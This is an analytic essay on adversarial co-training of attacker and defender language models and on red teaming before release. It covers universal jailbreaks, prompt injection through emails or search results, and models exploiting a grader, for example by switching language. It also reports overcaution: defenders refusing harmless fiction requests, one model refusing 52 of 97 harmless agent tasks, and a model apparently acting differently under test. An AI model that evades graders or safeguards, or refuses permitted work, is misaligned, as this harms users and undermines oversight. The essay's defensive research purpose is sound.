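In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to make GRPO work for co-training after another team reported that it was unstable. Their method, AdvGRPO, makes three changes to the basic recipe.

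AdvGRPO combines several rewards, such as one for eliciting harm and another for writing a coherent prompt. It rescales each reward separately before adding them, so that a reward that varies a lot doesn't outweigh one that varies little. It also updates the attacker for ten steps, then the defender for ten steps, rather than switching after every step.

The last change is to train the attacker alone first. Resisting a weak attack is much easier than inventing a strong one, so if both models start untrained, the defender wins nearly every time and learns little.

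Bullwinkel and colleagues removed each change in turn and trained each version three times. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate across the three runs.

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 |
| Without separate rescaling | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 5.9% ± 5.0 |
| Switching after every step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |
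| Without the head start | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |

The full recipe has the best averages, but three runs with spreads this wide are weak evidence. Most clearly, results on WildJailbreak varied more between runs without the rescaling or the head start. None of the versions collapsed, so the changes seem to make good results more likely but don't seem essential for stability.

Training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer but less willing to answer harmless requests that look suspicious. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 32% of the time after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21% of the time after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of these harmless requests that the defender answered fell from 96% to 89%. The attack success rate doesn't show this decline, so *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which trains models against attacks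 spread over several turns, also reports how often they refuse harmless requests.

### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches one, the defender responds safely to any prompt, including prompts the attacker never tried.

The proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal always scores zero. At equilibrium, the defender's average score must therefore be at least zero, since it could otherwise do better by always refusing. If some prompt gave the defender an average score below zero, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

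Wen and colleagues note that the theorem shows safety only on average. If the attacker never sends a particular prompt, the defender could answer it harmfully 10% of the time, scoring −1, and give a safe, helpful answer the rest of the time, scoring 0.5. The average would be 0.35, which satisfies the theorem. They use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. Every reply the defender might give then scores at least zero.

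Both results depend on training reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say this is hard in practice, and Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. Players who keep adapting to each other can also cycle through the same strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

An approximate equilibrium would be almost good enough. If neither player could gain more than ε by changing its policy, the defender's average score would be at least −ε, and no single prompt could push it below −2ε. But measuring ε requires knowing how much the best possible attack would gain. That is the same problem that makes red teaming hard, so nobody can use the theorem to certify a model.

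The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. A real attacker model mostly writes the kinds of prompts it has learned to write, and Self-RedTeam penalises it for drifting too far from the original model, so it is unlikely to find the gibberish strings that gradient methods produce. Self-RedTeam's game also has only one prompt and one reply. When Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with X-Teaming, an outside method that plans attacks over several turns, the attacks still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88% before training.

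The last premise is that the grader is correct. The grader assigns the score r, so at equilibrium the defender gives replies that the grader rates as safe, even if the grader is wrong. Training therefore rewards both players for exploiting the grader's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to penalise defenders for switching to another language, which could otherwise evade the grader, and attackers for writing the harmful answer themselves. In one of OpenAI's training games, a rule banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation.

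*Peer Pressure* (2026) explains a related problem with evaluation. If the model that supplied the training rewards also grades the tests, the attack success rate partly measures that model. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the grader in training and in most of their tests, although they also compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues have better evidence that their gains are real, because their results were slightly better when they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard than when they used WildGuard for both.

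Even if all the premises held, the defender might be useless. La Malfa and colleagues show that always refusing can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the defender refuses every prompt, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply can score above zero. Every refusal scores zero, so the defender gains nothing by answering and the attacker gains nothing by changing its prompts. This defender satisfies the theorem just as well as one that answers every harmless question perfectly.

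Practical systems avoid this outcome by penalising needless refusals and adding ordinary conversations. These measures are sensible, but the resulting game is no longer the one in the theorem. I would treat the theorem as a reason to let both sides adapt, and judge the resulting models by testing them.

### How co-training fails

Attackers tend to repeat themselves, because an attacker that has found one effective tactic gains little by searching for another. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks. When the defender was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

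Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even when trained against a changing defender. They tried two techniques for keeping its wording varied, but its underlying strategy stayed much the same. They suspect this narrowness is why their defender remained weak against "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of human-written role-play jailbreaks, which still worked about 24% of the time, down from 39%.

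Training a defender on the newest attacks may also overwrite what it learned from older ones, which is why CEMMA keeps its archive. Wang and colleagues go back to the original defender in every round and retrain it on the collected attacks. Qi and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved filters, as in the attacker-by-defender table, and found that later filters resisted earlier attackers better, so their filter had apparently retained what it learned in earlier rounds.

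Other abilities may also decline. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning and maths from 75% to 67%. With the separate modules, it fell only to 74%, probably because the original weights stayed frozen.

The most serious failure is a defender that can stop the attacker it trained against but no others. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *CHASE* with five families of attack that they kept out of training. Their attacker started without any jailbreak templates and had to discover its own. Its reward multiplied a score for getting past the defender by a score for achieving the original goal, so it couldn't earn a high reward by making the request harmless.

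They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for how specific and convincing a reply is. Across the five families, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%. When they trained the same defender on attacks from only one family, PAIR, the reduction was 29%. This is good evidence that training on varied attacks helps a defender against unfamiliar ones.

The gains were uneven, though. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal, lost only 20% to 28% of its effect. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to PAIR's ability to adapt over several turns, but that can't be the whole explanation, because TAP also refines its prompts using the target's replies, and it lost about half of its effect. On one set of translated requests, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, so the training seems to have slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages.

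The defender also began to refuse many harmless requests set in fiction. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, and only 8% of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a tradeoff for blocking role-play jailbreaks. It would be a serious drawback for the detective-novel model, whose users would presumably ask for stories about murder.

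Qi and colleagues ran a harsher test of other researchers' defenders. Their attacker gathers tactics from public sources, combines them and learns from each refusal what to try next. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against the released defenders from both MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. That is far above the 7% that Wang and colleagues reported, even allowing for different tests and attack budgets. A training partner's low success rate is evidently a poor guide to how often other attackers will succeed.

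Their own filter did better against tactics they had excluded from its training. The success rate of those attacks fell from 54% against an early version to 26% against the last one, but only to 38% when the attacker got no feedback from the current filter. Co-training can therefore help a filter stop unfamiliar attacks, but about a quarter of them still worked, and the same team chose both the training attacks and the excluded ones.

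### Evidence from deployed models

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. The main evidence from a large commercial model comes from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI trained against a group of defenders. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

In each round, GPT-Red can change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. The defender has to ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing the task.

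In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one. Attacks developed on one of nine defenders often failed when OpenAI tried them on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

OpenAI also compared ways of training a smaller defender. The defender trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests, beating defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could test its drafts. This supports the central idea of co-training more directly than a comparison between two product releases, which differ in many other ways.

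OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-5.6 did not take part in GPT-Red's main training run. To make the evaluation harder, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held out whole datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the test where it did best.

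When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. After OpenAI corrected one grading error, none of the human-written attacks in the competition's dataset succeeded, but those were fixed attacks developed on older models. GPT-Red could adapt during a session, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A version trained against GPT-5.6 would be a tougher opponent, and OpenAI expects its stronger defenders to help it build one.

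These results are about prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and attacks that use images. Jailbreaks may also be harder to train on, because a simple program can rarely check the result. Training then depends on a grader model, which the attacker and the defender can both learn to fool.

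## Testing before, during and after release

A developer has to decide at some point that a model is ready, even though an automated attacker can keep training indefinitely. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, for GPT-5.6 on July 9 and for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It had eleven weeks between the first two cards and eight between the next two to find new attacks, repair the safeguards and test the repairs.

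### OpenAI's releases in 2026

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had given them, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it sent to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

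OpenAI also had evidence from other outside experts who had attacked the cyber safeguards. The launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from their campaigns, which shows that OpenAI had fixed those particular weaknesses. Only a new attempt could have shown whether the next universal jailbreak would take six hours to find or much longer.

For the next release, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That is about 80 years on a single A100 chip. OpenAI tested the best attack on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI's repairs.

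Four private red-teaming firms began testing on June 3 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch. AISI tested in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

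OpenAI's automated search had missed weaknesses that AISI's experts could find in an afternoon. A criminal would probably need longer, because the experts could read the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately. But the 0% result was for one attack, and it is weak evidence about the attacks that AISI would have tried next.

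OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway, partly because it judged the model better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It also argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required rises rapidly if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. This is a good reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks, but it applies much less to AISI's jailbreaks, which kept working through long tasks. Against those, OpenAI has to rely more on catching and banning the user.

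For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on old attacks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. A search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them. One part of the automated search took about 200,000 GPU hours. This figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, so it isn't comparable with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

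OpenAI also tested the models without their surrounding safeguards on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
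| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The test exaggerates the rise from 5.8% to 97.3%. OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier models, so earlier models were bound to do badly, and a new model might do much better just by being different. A separate test, in which attackers adapted over several turns, provides better evidence of real progress. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did.

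Results from outside testers also improved. On 1,810 prompt injections that Gray Swan selected from its competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In SecureBio's test, the complete system refused 82.9% of hazardous biology requests, up from 66.2%. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so some of that gain may come from a stricter setting.

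The four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task. This is encouraging, but the firms seem to have had less information than in the previous round. OpenAI mentions telling them which stage had blocked an attack, but doesn't mention showing them the safety reasoner's chain of thought. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing also includes no round by AISI, which has the best record of the testers and had broken the previous two models. It is therefore hard to tell how much harder Astra would have been for AISI to break.

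With GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside tester did get to check a repair, when SecureBio retested the DNA-screening refusals that an early variant had lost.

### Anthropic's severity grades

Anthropic also combines internal and external red teaming before a release. According to SC Media, more than 1,000 hours of this testing produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

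In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Fable 5 because of an alleged jailbreak that was reportedly narrow. A narrow jailbreak doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, but Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to discuss how serious this one was.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such findings, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on four scores:

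- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional grade, which it can then raise but not lower. It might raise the grade if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded informational regardless of the other scores. On a similar scale for the detective-novel model, a jailbreak that revealed only endings already on Wikipedia would score zero for capability gain.

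A jailbreak's grade can therefore change even if the jailbreak and the model don't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, when, in the example, no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability. A grade can also rise. A secret technique that took months to develop scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. A developer would need to regrade its open findings from time to time, especially after a leak.

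The draft doesn't specify which grade would delay a release or take a model offline. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which suggests that it wants to avoid jailbreaks of this top grade. This finding doesn't rule out high-severity jailbreaks. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic also gave the model's classifiers a wider safety margin, so they block more borderline requests.

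OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark either. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews a longer, confidential report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A rule against releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would have stopped GPT-5.6 and probably most other leading models. A workable rule would have to set a minimum for the effort a jailbreak takes or a maximum for its severity. But a developer that chooses the limit only after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its model meets.

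### What outside testers need

Outside testers need access to the same system that users will get. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6's testers a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour. Testers also need to run the model with blocking off, or have the developer do it, because otherwise they can't tell whether a jailbreak weakens the model. If the jailbroken model could solve only 12% of CyberGym tasks with blocking off, for example, the 10.0% success rate would mean that blocking had little effect.

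Testers save time if they are told about the safeguards, because they don't have to guess which layer refused a request. Experience helps too. OpenAI prefers to work with the same firms over several launches, because they learn its policies and don't have to start from scratch each time. But regular testers may develop habits, so a developer should want some newcomers as well.

Testers also need enough time to attack the repaired system. They should do more than replay the original jailbreak, since the developer has presumably already done that. In the GPT-5.5 case, AISI needed a correctly configured version and at least about six more hours to look for a way around the repair. If a developer keeps changing the safeguards until the day of release, outside testers can't retest them until the public is already using the model.

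Good access doesn't give testers any say over how developers respond to their findings. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that, in FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

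### When to test again

A new model is a reason to test again, and so is an update to a model that keeps its name. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the same safeguards as before, but the July versions remained in use in its coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore in use at once, and a jailbreak that failed on one might have worked on the other.

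A new model needs testing even if it uses an earlier model's safeguards, as GPT-6 Sol and Luna do with those of their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Sol and Luna also resisted jailbreaks less well than Astra (see the table of refusals), so a developer can't assume that one model's result applies to the rest of its family.

Changes in who can use a model, or in what it can do, are also reasons to test again. Vetted security researchers can use Astra with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write proof-of-concept exploits, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A criminal who took over a researcher's account would therefore face much weaker safeguards than an ordinary user does. Four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI also began offering always-on agents powered by the model. An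 agent that runs all day reads more untrusted text than a chatbot does, so the earlier injection tests may not cover it well.

A developer has reason to test when a new attack technique is published, an attack on a rival's model succeeds, or a much stronger attacker model becomes available. Even without these events, it should probably run a new search every few months, since it won't hear about every attack.

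A month of expert red teaming after every change would be impractical. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists so many new models and updates that the company's testers would never finish. It is more realistic to rerun old attacks and an automated search after each change, and bring in experts when the model becomes much more capable, the safeguards change substantially or the automated results get worse. Automated tests can miss problems, as they did with GPT-5.6, so some expert tests should also run on a fixed schedule.

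### Proposals for common rules

Each developer currently chooses its own tests and how to report them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and publish the rate of false positives with their results. It also recommends reporting how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed. Publishing the false positive rate would make it much harder for a developer to improve its headline figure by refusing more harmless questions.

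GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, and specify in advance how the safeguards must get stronger as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse. It also wants a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, instead of one per model. The difference Daybreak Blue makes to Astra is a good reason for this.

The report also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results into a judgement about which kinds of attacker a system can withstand. GovAI acknowledges this part is preliminary. Existing tests mostly measure the model and leave out much of what surrounds it, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

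FAR.AI's Minimal Standard uses the attacks from its leaderboard. Anyone can apply a standard like this now, and some leading models would fail it. Because it doesn't test against attackers who adapt, it works better as a condition for release than as proof that a release is safe.

A common scale for grading jailbreaks may arrive sooner. Anthropic worked on its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI said before Astra's launch that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Shared grades would let developers compare findings, but developers would still need to agree on how to respond to a high grade.

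### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Some of the most useful tests after release come from independent testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these testers often have no safe way to report what they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Looking for jailbreaks may also breach the developer's terms of use.

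OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but researchers have to be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has already fixed. It isn't clear whether they may warn a rival developer if the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic also has a more open but unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the government's intervention. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

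Confidentiality is useful because a published jailbreak can help criminals until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and describe their work in general terms once it is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year round.

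For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each report, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, although developers don't have to respond.

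Publishing the details of a patched software flaw mainly endangers people who haven't installed the patch, but publishing the details of a repaired jailbreak may help attackers find a variant that still works. Google says that jailbreaks require long-term work and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support them on how quickly a first repair can be made, but not on how well it holds against attackers who adapt. This doubt about repairs is a reason to publish fewer details, and maybe to wait longer before publishing, but not to ignore the reports.

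### Legal duties

No law in force seems to set a schedule for repeated tests of safeguards. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, its Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how often. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves.

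California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A promise in the framework to retest after every major change is therefore legally binding, so developers that leave it out have more freedom. The US government used export controls, rather than a testing law, to act against Fable 5.

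## What repeated red teaming cannot establish

Even if a law required developers to test their safeguards every month, they still wouldn't know whether an undiscovered attack exists. More frequent testing also does little about other problems, such as who does the testing and what happens to a model after its developer releases the weights.

### What a failed search shows

Nasr and colleagues write that testing can never prove a defence robust. At most, it can show that a tester tried very hard to break the defence and failed.

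Cryptographers define security more strictly, as resistance to every attacker within some limit on computing power, including attackers who use methods nobody has thought of. They can then often prove that a cipher is at least as hard to break as a well-known mathematical problem is to solve. Usually nobody has proved that the problem itself is hard. People believe it is because many have tried to solve it and failed, so cryptography also relies on nobody having found an attack. But cryptographers can say exactly what counts as a break, while AI developers have no exact definition of harmful help. AI developers also replace the system under attack every few months, so it doesn't get the decades of attacks that a mathematical problem can.

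A failed attack is still evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks a weak safeguard, and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the safeguard is weak are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that a safeguard is weak by nine, which lowers a 50% chance to 10%. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong safeguards, the chance falls only to 40%, because the team rarely fails against either kind. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a team's failures informative, and the team must also fail much more often against strong safeguards than against weak ones.

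A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes thousands of prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes.

Developers could estimate q₁ by having the team attack a system they know to be weak, but Kaur says almost none report such a figure. Estimating q₀ is even harder. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, so that record can't show how often its team would fail against a really strong safeguard.

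Failed campaigns help developers judge whether a jailbreak takes an afternoon or several months, which may matter more to them than proof, but extrapolating beyond the effort tested is risky. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. That calculation is roughly right for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for a hundred, and it could be too optimistic for another model or attacker.

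### Comparing results between tests

A better tester makes the same system look weaker, so a developer's safeguards may seem to be getting worse when it hires better testers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why comparing test results is harder for language models than it was for image classifiers.

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had agreed on narrow rules. For example, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and won if the classifier gave the wrong label. Progress was slow even under these rules, but people could measure it. An attacker of a language model can write anything, and no formal rule determines whether the reply is harmful. It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a model repeats a harmful paragraph because the prompt asked it to, it has produced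 harmful text without revealing any interesting weakness.

Developers also update closed models without announcing it. If a researcher can't reproduce a published attack, the original result may have been wrong, or the developer may have fixed the model since then.

Published attack success rates are often not comparable because they measure different things. For example, one may be based on a single reply to each request and another on the best of many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to calling a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate.

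Testers should specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they draw from, and what access and resources the attacker has. Two attack success rates are comparable only if these definitions are comparable and the tests measure what they define accurately. The definition of success also has to be sensible. If testers defined an unsafe reply as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", everyone would agree on the score, but the score would not measure safety.

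One solution is to run the same attacks on every model, as Timm and colleagues did for FAR.AI's leaderboard. That makes the ranking fair, but they had to leave out adaptive attacks to keep the work feasible. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should work on small, formal problems, like the pixel game. This would make progress easier to measure, though real attackers won't keep to the limits that such problems set.

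### Defences fitted to the developer's own attackers

A developer that trains its defence on its own attackers will get better at stopping those attackers, but this may not help much against others. Qi and colleagues, for example, broke two co-trained defenders more than 92% of the time.

According to Nasr and colleagues, training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks didn't make them robust. Training them on attacks optimised during training made them robust, but only to the kinds of attack included. Co-training a language model probably has the same limit, and the range of possible attacks on language models is much larger.

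The usual remedy is to test against held-out attackers, as OpenAI did, which gives good evidence the first time. But the developer uses the results to decide what to release, so the held-out attackers gradually influence the defence too. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a safeguard, each letting through 10% of attacks on average. If it tests each version on 100 held-out attacks and keeps the one that lets through the fewest, that version's measured rate will typically be about 5%, half its true rate, even though no version was trained on those attacks.

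A fresh test of the chosen version would correct this. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep the held-out tests and control access to them. Outside red teams serve a similar purpose, especially if they include newcomers.

### Test conditions and real conditions

Test conditions make red teamers stronger than real attackers in some ways and weaker in others. The British testers in OpenAI's 2025 exercise worked with account bans switched off, and later teams could see which classifier had stopped them. But testers stop when their contract ends, while a criminal can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

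Real attackers can also choose the easiest target. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning settings, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. An attacker could use whichever setting is easiest to jailbreak, or switch to another developer's model. Good safeguards on one model protect society less if an equally capable model has poor ones.

Models may also behave differently in tests. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, even when there were no injections. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks and became more cautious. If so, its resistance to injections there may be misleading.

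Kaur compared the prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because most users aren't attackers and a safety test shouldn't look like ordinary traffic. Comparing the test prompts with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks creating one is more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

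Developers can measure some of these differences separately. For example, they can turn off bans so that testers can keep working, and record when they would have banned an ordinary user. They can't do much to simulate an attacker who has two years to work.

### Scarce experts and late repairs

Expert testing is slow, and a confident conclusion requires a lot of it. By Kaur's formula, even a team that breaks 90% of weak safeguards and only 10% of strong ones would have to fail three times to cut the odds that a safeguard is weak by a factor of a hundred. Each attempt needs a fresh start, preferably with new people. Gleave's team takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models, and OpenAI's major releases in 2026 were only eight to eleven weeks apart.

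Results also depend heavily on the attackers' skill. In FAR.AI's tests, one expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were about twelve times as likely to be universal jailbreaks as random combinations were. A developer that can't hire such an expert may conclude that its model is much safer than it is. Automated attackers help when experts are scarce, but OpenAI's huge automated search still missed jailbreaks that the British experts found within hours.

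Repeated testing can't undo harm that occurs before a jailbreak is fixed. Suppose a criminal finds a jailbreak 20 days before the red team does, and the developer then needs five days to fix it. The criminal has 25 days to use it, and an instant fix would remove only five of them. Finding the jailbreak sooner would help much more, and that may depend on monitoring real users rather than running more tests.

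Good safeguards also take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. A developer that starts a month before launch probably can't build safeguards as strong, however many testers it hires.

### Whether to publish attacks

Red teams produce working attacks, and publishing them helps criminals as well as defenders. Most of the techniques behind FAR.AI's $58 jailbreaks of Grok, for example, were already public. Someone who had to invent them all would have needed far more time and skill.

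But the same techniques produced no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Both companies had presumably read the same papers, and publication seems to have helped the developers who paid attention to them.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack, but think that keeping it secret would be more dangerous because people would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. This argument is strong in their case because most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Rando and colleagues add that secrecy in other areas of security has kept researchers out and led to serious breaches.

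These are good reasons to publish the method and the success rate but not full prompts, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep secret. FAR.AI left operational details out of its public report. It sent the full version to the developers first and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. The disadvantage is that other people, including newcomers who might have found a mistake, can't check the results.

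This compromise makes most sense for models that a developer can still repair, which excludes weights that people have already downloaded.

### Weights that nobody can recall

FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. FAR.AI is a safety organisation and had good reasons to do this, but a criminal could use such a model in the same way. DeepSeek's later releases will not change the copies people already have.

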